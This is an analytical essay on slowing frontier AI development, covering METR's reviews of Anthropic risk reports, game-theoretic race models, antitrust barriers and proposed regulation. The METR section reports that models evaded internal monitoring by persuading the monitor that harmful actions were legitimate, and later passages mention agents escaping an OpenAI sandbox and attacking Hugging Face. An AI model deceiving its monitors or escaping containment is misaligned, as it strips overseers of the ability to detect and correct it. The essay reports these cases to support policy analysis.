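METR also acknowledged that it felt pressure because a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and I see no sign of a whitewash in the report. But an investigator who depends on being invited back is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

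### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's August risk report concluded that, as of 15 July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, but thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

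This matters more for pacing than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe because its ability is limited, that reassurance stops holding as the model becomes more capable, and Anthropic's models have improved quickly since July.

The review also found that the concealment test Anthropic had used to estimate whether a model could evade its internal monitoring missed some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models used such tactics in later incidents. The private version of the risk report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker, and some forms of sabotage more likely, than the public version implied. They urged Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld and to have people test the monitoring system from end to end by attacking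 it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before METR got its new access, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could test the company's reasoning but had to accept its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

METR had much more data for the work it published on 5 November on AI's contribution to research. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private report's conclusion was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from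 the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would not have known how close this judgment was if an outsider had not read both versions.

The public still cannot check it. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's companion assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could redact anything non-public from both publications, a broader right than the one in its October terms. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

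| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | What the lab could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts | Redact non-public information |
| Mythos 5.1 assessment, September | Ten working days with the model; the lab's own scores | Edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it |
| Research acceleration, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information |
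| Embedded team, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team sees | Redact set categories, but not veto |

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" safety is premature because the labs' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other labs could then copy what works, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were any good.

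The argument is persuasive about safety cases, where the evidence needs interpreting, but it is weaker when applied to a promise to delay. Whether a training run began before January is a matter of fact, which an evaluator can report without publishing the logs. Pacing commitments may therefore be easier to verify than claims about safety, if the lab states them precisely.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

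Anthropic bases this arrangement on bank supervision. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot trouble before it threatens the public. The same reasoning applies when no one outside a lab has used its best model.

Dave Karpf, who accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, objects that bank supervisors matter because they are backed by penalties. He is right that this sets them apart from embedded evaluators. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it repaired its management and risk controls, and kept the limit in place for more than seven years. The limit was a conditional pacing measure that the bank had to accept. If METR found that Anthropic had used a new model in capabilities research on the third day of its 14-day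 wait, METR could only publish the fact.

Publishing findings does put some pressure on labs. Anthropic attracts customers and staff partly through its reputation for safety, and lawmakers read METR's work. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents in September. METR can also tell the public things that bank examiners usually cannot, because their reports are confidential. But bad publicity works best against companies that care about their reputation for safety, and the labs most likely to cheat may be the ones that care least about it.

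Penalties are not enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not acted forcefully enough. A regulator would need both the power to stop a lab and the will to use it while the lab was still doing well. Amodei's proposed law would require evaluators and let the government block dangerous work, which would address much of Karpf's objection.

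### Money, dismissal and secrecy

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

Funding is the least of these problems. METR relies on donations, and in the six months to August it raised commitments of about $71 million. It took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Accenture's position is more awkward, because Anthropic is paying for its work directly despite saying that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic would prefer a pooled industry fund or public money, but neither exists yet. Industry money need not compromise a supervisor. One of the main US bank regulators gets its funding from fees on the banks it oversees,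 but those banks cannot withhold the fees when they dislike a finding.

Personal ties are harder to remove. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. METR has also faced the opposite suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. The October review suggests that METR's staff can be blunt about Anthropic, but one review cannot show what they would do if a bad finding threatened a major launch. Having more than one evaluator with full access would help, and Anthropic says it wants several.

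The METR team works under an enforceable contract, but no law requires Anthropic to renew it. In the earlier exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. A lab could make it harder to dismiss evaluators by promising in advance to announce any dismissal, give its reasons, and let the evaluators publish a final statement.

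The evaluators must accept strict secrecy in return. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The team at Anthropic is also separated from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects trade secrets, but it leaves the team's six members with few colleagues who can check their judgement, and makes it harder to compare labs. Still, the caution is reasonable, because attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

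### What an evaluator would need to see

To confirm a delay, an evaluator has to compare the lab's earlier plans with records of what it did.

- Release: the evaluator needs the job record that shows when training ended, the original launch plan, and the test results that led to the delay. Figures on spare chips would help to rule out the possibility that the lab simply could not serve the model to customers. A log of internal use would show whether staff carried on with it freely. For Anthropic's open-ended pause, the crucial figure is how many attacks from a fixed set its misuse classifiers catch, before and after the improvement.
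- Training run: the evaluator needs the original schedule, with the start date and the number of chips, and logs from every cluster the lab owns or rents. Between November and January those logs should show no job resembling the postponed run under another name. The new run should also start from scratch, not from weights that a supposed experiment produced in December. Anthropic's ban on sharing architecture need not prevent this check, because chip-hours are enough to measure the size of a run.
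- Research compute: the evaluator needs an inventory of chips that matches purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use, so that nothing runs off the books. The next step is to open the random sample of 30 supposedly unrelated projects that Larsen and Dean suggested. If one project in ten has the wrong label, the sample will include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only one in fifty does, the chance falls to 45%, and the evaluator needs about 150 projects to reach 95%. Contracts with data suppliers belong in the check too. Anthropic's exclusion of customer data could hide training on customers' work, unless the evaluator can at least see which jobs used it.
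- Waiting period: the evaluator needs a dated hash of each checkpoint, the log of requests to the new model, the origins of the code and data in the next training run, and the lab's reasons for deciding which models had to wait. Conversations with capability researchers would help as well, since they know which model they were using on day three.

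## Getting rival labs to slow together

An evaluator can confirm that a lab waited as promised, but the lab still has to worry about what its rivals did meanwhile. The July signers said competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that is true and what would change it.

### Two labs and a shared risk

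Suppose labs A and B compete for a market worth 10 units of profit a month, and each month each lab either races or slows. If both race or both slow, each earns 5 units. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Racing also adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both labs, so every lab that races lowers each lab's expected profit by 2 units. The numbers are illustrative. The table gives A's result first.

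| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Labs A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows, A's payoff is 6 for racing and 5 for slowing. If B races, A's payoff is 1 for racing and 0 for slowing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by slowing together.

In this example, a lab always earns 3 more units of profit by racing, so racing is in its interest as long as its own loss from the added risk is less than 3. If that loss were 4, slowing would be its best choice whatever B did. Much of the argument over stopping alone is about the size of this loss. A lab that considers only its own interest also ignores the harm to everyone else, which would be nearly all of the harm in a real disaster.

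The game changes if the first lab to race creates most of the danger, costing each lab 4 units, and a second racer adds only 1. A then gets 8 − 4 = 4 by racing alone, less than the 5 it gets if both slow. But if B races, A gets −2 by slowing and 0 by racing. Each lab now wants to do whatever the other does, and would slow if it were sure its rival would too. A leader who offers to pause if others do, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did in January, has no reason to break his word in this game, whereas in the first game he has a reason to make the offer and then race.

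*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing are wrong to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, that people overestimate the prize, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, a lab may not face a dilemma, because slowing would already be in its interest. Labs are competing both to build superintelligence and to win next quarter's sales, and this conclusion is more plausible for the first race than for the second.

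### What checking and repetition change

Labs deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a way out of the first game. Suppose lab A promises to slow down as long as lab B does, and to race once it discovers that B has not. B can gain 1 unit a month by cheating until A finds out. After that, both labs race, and B is 4 units a month worse off than if it had kept its word.

Whether this deters B depends on how long the cheating stays hidden and how likely the race is to last. A cheat gets 6 a month until it is caught and 1 a month from then on, while an honest lab gets 5 a month throughout. If *δ* is the chance that the race is still open a month later, and *k* is the number of months it takes to detect cheating, an honest lab can expect to do at least as well as a cheat when *δ* to the power *k* is at least 0.2. A can therefore take up to 15 months to catch B and still deter it if there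 is a 10% chance each month that somebody wins the race for good, but only two months if that chance is 50%.

Promises to slow together get weaker as the decisive stage approaches. A lab that thinks its next model might settle the race has little to fear from retaliation afterwards. If both labs know which month will be the last, neither has a reason to slow in it, so neither has a reason to slow in the month before, and the agreement can collapse. Checks that are good enough in 2026 may be far too slow a year later, and a report from evaluators every few months would not be enough near the end.

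Labs would need less trust in each other if each lab's promise to slow down took effect only when the other's did, and if somebody could enforce both promises. Lab B would then choose between slowing together, with a payoff of 5, and racing together, with a payoff of 1.

People in experiments respond to rivals similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices could result from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only from an appetite for risk. Participants carried only their own risk, whereas a lab shares the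 danger it creates with everybody, so it has less reason to be careful than they did.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known formal model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

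A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the other team can win only by cutting its safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its score would then also be just under *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it scores (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls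 to 60%, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

A race becomes more dangerous when more teams join and when teams know more about one another's capability. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity between teams is total. Two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five such teams each choose 0.2. If two teams can see the gap between their capabilities, the winner's safety level averages only 0.33, because the average gap is one third. Labs therefore have reason to be careful about which facts they publish, since capability scores could make a race more dangerous, though evidence that a rival has slowed could make it less so.

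The model leaves out the second effect because its teams choose once, at the same time, and cannot make a deal or check that others are keeping it. It shows how bad a race could be without coordination, but it is no evidence that coordination would fail. It also assumes that one winner takes everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that only the winner's AI is dangerous. The last assumption already looks doubtful, since no one had won the race when agents attacked Hugging Face.

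*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds. Careful developers give up some payoff in each round and move at a speed of 1, while careless ones move faster. The number of rounds needed to reach the goal matters a great deal, because a prize a few rounds away can outweigh everything a team earns on the way. In this model, too, only careless developers face the risk.

*Racing to the Precipice* treats a lab's lead over its rivals as time it can use for safety, and Amodei says the leads among American labs are only a few months. Six weeks is a large share of such a lead, and a lab that uses those weeks in November won't have them when it nears the dangerous level. But if Lifland is right that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the company has given up much more of its commercial lead than of its research lead.

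### Stopping alone

A lab can slow down alone, without a treaty, waiver or shared definition. Some people are impatient with labs that say otherwise. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, told those who want to slow to "go ahead". Slowing alone also tests whether a company means what it says.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on. Nine months later, it delayed a pretraining run without waiting for other labs to do the same. The two decisions are compatible, since a company can more easily accept a delay whose length it chooses than one that a rule might force on it at a bad moment. But rivals can plan around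 a rule more easily than around voluntary delays, because they can only guess at a company's future choices.

The wider argument intensified in November, after the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a view that had spread among people worried about AI. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. On this view, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its worried employees, including those who work on safety, should resign. A country should restrict AI even if others, such as China, will not.

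Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to preserve a fallback, Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes the fallback as a sequence.

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race now and widen their lead over those that do not.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
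3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander argues that if the careful companies stop today, nobody will be in a position to do this. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that a company needs a lead and some market power to take costly precautions, such as heavy monitoring or a delay when something looks wrong, and that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and take greater risks. He also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he sees little danger in racing for now. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, although Decker says his views are independent of the company.

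Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the plan on moral and practical grounds. He borrows Alexander's earlier idea that people should prefer methods that work better for good causes than for bad ones. Racing ahead because "we are the good guys" is not such a method, since every company and country can say the same. He writes that the thoughtful version of the plan is, in practice, much the same as openly seeking American dominance. He says he has only medium confidence in these arguments.

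Alexander replied that Buterin was wrong about what Alexander wanted. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander as saying that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most serious about alignment. He accepts that they may fail to arrange the second.

That risk looks large to me, because the plan puts the agreement at the worst time. Near superintelligence, a few weeks of secret racing might decide the outcome, so the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter cheating. Companies would be more likely to keep the agreement if they had already practised slowing together when the stakes were lower.

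Mowshowitz grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and that many of the good outcomes would then come from the fallback. But he thinks the two strategies are less opposed than Alexander suggests. He argues that reasonable forms of stopping could help both, although extreme ones might harm the fallback. He is also sure that people who resign and raise the alarm have an effect. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is some evidence for this. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, notes that Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly said that Coxon was right about the danger, and Amodei's essay followed within days. It is unclear whether the resignation hastened the essay.

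Most of this debate concerns a lab that stops for good. Irving argues that Alexander picked a weak version of the idea and proposes a better one. In Irving's version, a lab stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. It defines what counts as stopping in a way that suits how its own teams work, and invites other companies to help improve the definition. If no other company follows, the lab resumes the work it stopped.

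The first two-lab table shows why such a trial can make sense. Suppose both labs are racing and A slows for one month to see whether B will follow. A gets 0 that month instead of 1. If B then joins in, A gets 5 a month instead of 1 for as long as the race lasts. If the race has a 10% chance of ending each month, the trial is worth it when B is more than about 3% likely to follow. If that chance is 50%, B has to be more than 25% likely to follow. A real lab would lose more than this if customers left and did not come back, but its loss would still be limited, unlike the loss from a permanent stop.

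A lab planning such a trial should write down beforehand what counts as following and when it will decide. Otherwise it will be arguing about whether a rival has slowed while that rival tries to win its customers.

### Matching a rival step by step

Labs can also slow down in small steps, each waiting for the others to respond before taking the next. Nuclear testing is the classic precedent. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained, and less than two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban. But an earlier informal halt had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In both cases each side could detect the other's explosions, whereas a training run gives off no comparable signal.

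Rivals can more easily match measures they can see. A competitor can see that Anthropic has postponed a release or given the evaluator METR access, but it would have to take the company's or an evaluator's word that Anthropic's capability researchers are not using a new model for 14 days. Labs that want rivals to copy their measures should start with visible ones, or publish enough evidence that they are carrying out the others.

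Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a theory of how labs can come to match each other's safety practices without a deal. In hiring, for example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic over other companies because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell those companies why. After a few such conversations, he says, the companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

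Amodei admits a tension in the theory, because a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz uses this against him, arguing that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards that he finds badly inadequate. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can raise standards, though less strongly. The theory therefore justifies good behaviour by whoever leads, but gives much weaker support to the effort to stay in front.

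The mechanism also works better for some measures than for others. Recruits may like that METR has desks at the company, and customers may value a safer model, but neither group has an obvious reason to reward a company for improving its models more slowly.

### Why an agreement could break the law

Labs could avoid much of this guesswork by agreeing on a common limit, but American competition law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge many others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Because Section 1 applies only to agreements, companies may lawfully make the same choice independently, even when each is watching the others.

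AI companies compete largely by improving their models, so a pact to improve them more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to limit output or quality. In a similar case in 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, and they settled the suit.

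A safety motive may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law either. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a defendant could not justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. The case for pacing is close to the argument the Court rejected, because it holds that competition drives labs to move too fast.

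In September, consumers sued four labs over an alleged agreement to slow down together. According to Stan, the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as its acceptance. They add that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite no internal documents. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement, but do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

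Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the alleged harm is a loss in the value of subscriptions. It adds that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, which is mostly what Amodei's November essay did.

The weak point in the complaint is the agreement, because a court may find it hard to say what the companies agreed to do. In September neither Amodei nor Altman named a limit, a date or an amount by which to slow, and all their American competitors kept releasing models or preparing to. But the defendants will have to explain what they discussed in those weeks, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption will not help their defense.

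A public promise to slow down if a rival does the same also carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a maker of newspaper inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to describe pricing plans that depended on how its only competitor behaved. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, although the two companies had made no deal. A lab that adopts Irving's plan would be wise to announce its own pause and reasons, and to have a lawyer review anything it says about what rivals should do.

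### Lawful routes to coordination

Amodei called some of the coordination he wanted "legally challenging" and asked for a narrow waiver. But the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for a loss of competition, they would soon accept other social goals too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

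Labs have several possible routes, and they offer very different amounts of protection.

| Route | What the labs would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from the Justice Department, or FTC advisory opinion | Describe a planned agreement and ask whether the agency would challenge it | Customers and states can still sue |
| Standards body | Write common tests or safety procedures in an open process | A standard that is really a cap on progress is still risky |
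| Defense Production Act agreement | Join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence | It needs a willing administration and a defence purpose |
| New exemption | Coordinate within limits that Congress writes | Congress may write it badly, or too broadly |
| Regulation | Obey a limit that the government sets | It needs a law or an agency with the power |

A review letter is the quickest first step, and several of the Chamber's experts suggested one. It would work best for a definite proposal, such as a 60-day waiting period with a named auditor, because an agency can't say much about a general wish to go slower. The letter would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs. A standards body suits shared measurements, such as the common perplexity test Larsen and colleagues have in mind. A 2004 law limits the damages such a body may have to pay, but does not extend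 that limit to its member companies.

The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence in court if they act within an approved agreement. The government used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies during the pandemic, but nobody has used it to slow a technology down.

Until one of these routes is open, labs can still share safety methods and incident reports with little risk. They should not discuss launch dates, training schedules or prices, and they should keep minutes of their meetings.

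### Endorsing and matching

Almost every leading lab has someone who has praised pacing, which makes it easy to overestimate how many have done anything.

| Company | What its leader said | What the company has done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman agreed in September and promised the same access for evaluators | Signed up four assessors, with less access than an employee has; writes safety cases before major reinforcement learning runs |
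| Google DeepMind | Hassabis agreed, according to Trent | Worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Lehane; no slowdown reported |
| Meta | Zuckerberg opposed restrictions | No matching step reported |
| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote "Dario is right" | No matching step reported |

OpenAI is the only rival that has visibly followed Anthropic, and it has done so more on checking than on slowing down. It did stop training some models this autumn, a bigger sacrifice than any Anthropic had made by then, but it was reacting to its own failures. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a sandbox. Rivals can't count on such a pause because OpenAI alone decides when it ends.

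That pause was only a weak test of whether other labs stop when a leader does, because OpenAI did not ask anyone to join in. Google and Anthropic kept releasing models. Anthropic later postponed its pretraining run, but for reasons of its own.

DeepMind's position is harder to determine, because it took part in the talks Lehane described but kept up its rapid releases. Lehane's remark suggests that the talks might still produce something, but so far they are known mainly from a sentence that now appears in a lawsuit.

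Meta's position is clearer. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compares a slowdown pact to the oil producers' cartel and writes that Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part of one". This affects the other labs too, because a pact among four labs gives the fifth a chance to catch up. Musk signed the 2023 letter and still launched an AI company, so his endorsement should count for little until SpaceXAI acts on it.

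By early December, no other lab was reported to have adopted a wait similar to Anthropic's 14-day one, which was then only days old. A fair test would be whether any rival announces its own wait by the spring, with a start date and someone to check it.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics suspect that a slowdown is good business for the companies that ask for it. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat", and that Anthropic has used existential risk as marketing since it was founded. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for restraint, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion market.

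The charge has some force. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and both companies halve their speed, the rival needs six months to reach the level Anthropic has today. Anthropic would have the better product for twice as long, and both would spend less on the race. Amodei wrote openly in September that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

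But this depends on the measure. A capability ceiling would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up. A waiting period that covers only models which advance the frontier would delay the leader every time, while a company in third place could start using its new model the same day. The wait would also most hold back the lab whose models speed up its research the most, and METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic's models help its research a great deal. A percentage cap on research computing power comes closest to keeping the labs in their current order, because the company with the most chips stays ahead.

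Amodei argues in Anthropic's defence that it has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz has examined several of these cases and finds that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice. The delay to pretraining and the transfer of senior staff look like real sacrifices, and a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would not have needed to make them first.

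A regulator doesn't need to know Amodei's motives, which nobody can read from outside. It can ask which company would lose the most from each proposed rule, and be suspicious of any rule under which the leaders lose nothing. It can also ask whether Anthropic will accept a rule that hurts it more than its rivals. Anthropic could answer that now by supporting a waiting period that applies only to whichever lab is in front.

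## Adding government power and an understanding with China

A law would bind every American lab, including any that doesn't want to slow down. Each company would know that its competitors faced the same limit and a penalty for breaking it, so none would have to rely on a rival's word. But Congress has no authority over labs in China, which limits how much an American law can slow the frontier.

### From blocking a release to blocking a training run

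In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. Until then Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency, and had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois on that basis. Amodei now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, and by November he wanted a good deal more than that.

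| | June proposal | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than a set amount of computing power | New frontier models, from the start of training |
| Who tests them | A government agency, or private organisations that it authorises | The same |
| What the government may block | Deployment | Commercial release, internal deployment and training |
| Limits on that power | Four named risks only; protection against political favouritism | A "well-defined administrative process" |
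| Limits on speed | None | A waiting period and capability thresholds |

The four risks named in June were cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei already thought stricter rules might follow if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he did not want to go further than the evidence supported.

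The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why a power over deployment may be too narrow. One of the models involved was unreleased and OpenAI was still testing it, so a regulator who could only block launches could not have stopped that testing.

Parekh calls the November version close to a licence to train and considers it the essay's most far-reaching idea. The licence comparison is slightly overstated, since a lab would not need permission to start a run. But the agency could stop a run if a model was too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. A lab about to spend billions on a run would therefore probably ask first.

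### What a defined process has to settle

The US government has already switched off frontier models without such a process. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. Parekh identifies them as Anthropic's and counts 20 days. Grech (2026) writes in *Dario Is Right* that the Commerce Department had used an export order to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. A company that cannot check each user's nationality may have to shut everyone out.

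Anthropic also has a particular reason to want protection from favouritism, because it is asking for a power that a hostile administration could use against it first. Grech reports that in February the company refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Trump banned it from federal systems.

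Amodei wants to avoid what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but has only outlined a procedure. One part of it could follow the FAA's process for suspending an airline's certificate in an emergency. The order takes effect at once, and an independent board has 60 days to decide the appeal. A similar rule for AI would keep a dangerous run stopped while the lab argued its case, and would prevent an official from ruining a company by never reaching a decision.

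The statute would have to settle several other points.

- Notice: the lab tells the agency before a large run starts. Otherwise the agency may learn of the run only when it is over.
- The standard: the law defines "unacceptable risk", or at least names the kinds of harm that count. June's list of four risks was clearer on this than November's wording.
- Reasons: the agency gives them in writing, with a confidential part for details that would help an attacker or a competitor.
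- Restarting: the order names the evidence that would lift it, such as a score on a containment test, so that the lab knows what to work on.

A procedure would still leave the contested judgement calls that worry Lifland, but it would let a court see who made them and on what grounds.

### Stricter states and ordinary lawsuits

Federal law can displace ("preempt") state law on the same subject. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that a federal AI bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". If Congress required a 60-day waiting period and California required 90 days, a Californian lab would wait 90 days under a federal floor and 60 under a federal ceiling.

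The choice matters more for pacing than for most regulation, because a lab can't train its models at a different pace for each state. The strictest state with authority over a lab would set that lab's pace everywhere. Opponents of state rules object that one legislature could then make national policy, and that fifty sets of rules may conflict. But a ceiling would also prevent states from setting stricter rules if Congress wrote a weak law. In 2025, Amodei publicly fought an attempt to preempt state laws without a federal law to replace them.

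His phrase "in most areas" allows for exceptions. Mowshowitz would allow preemption for ordinary matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but not for frontier models. Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws about a year ago, but according to Parekh, Republican and Democratic states carried on regardless.

Amodei would also leave tort liability intact, so people harmed by a company could still sue it. A lab that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay in proportion to its fault, even if it had obeyed the AI law. This gives labs a reason to act on dangers the regulator missed. Companies can fairly object that they could be penalized even when they followed the official rules, although American courts often treat such rules as a minimum.

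Liability can't replace regulation, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so lawsuits alone give it too little reason to be careful. Lawsuits also come only after the damage is done, which is too late in the worst cases.

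### What the White House offered instead

Trump rejected pacing almost immediately. According to Grech, he first dismissed it on a visit to Ireland, saying that it would give China an advantage and that "negative forces" were behind the alarm. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called the premise a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one.

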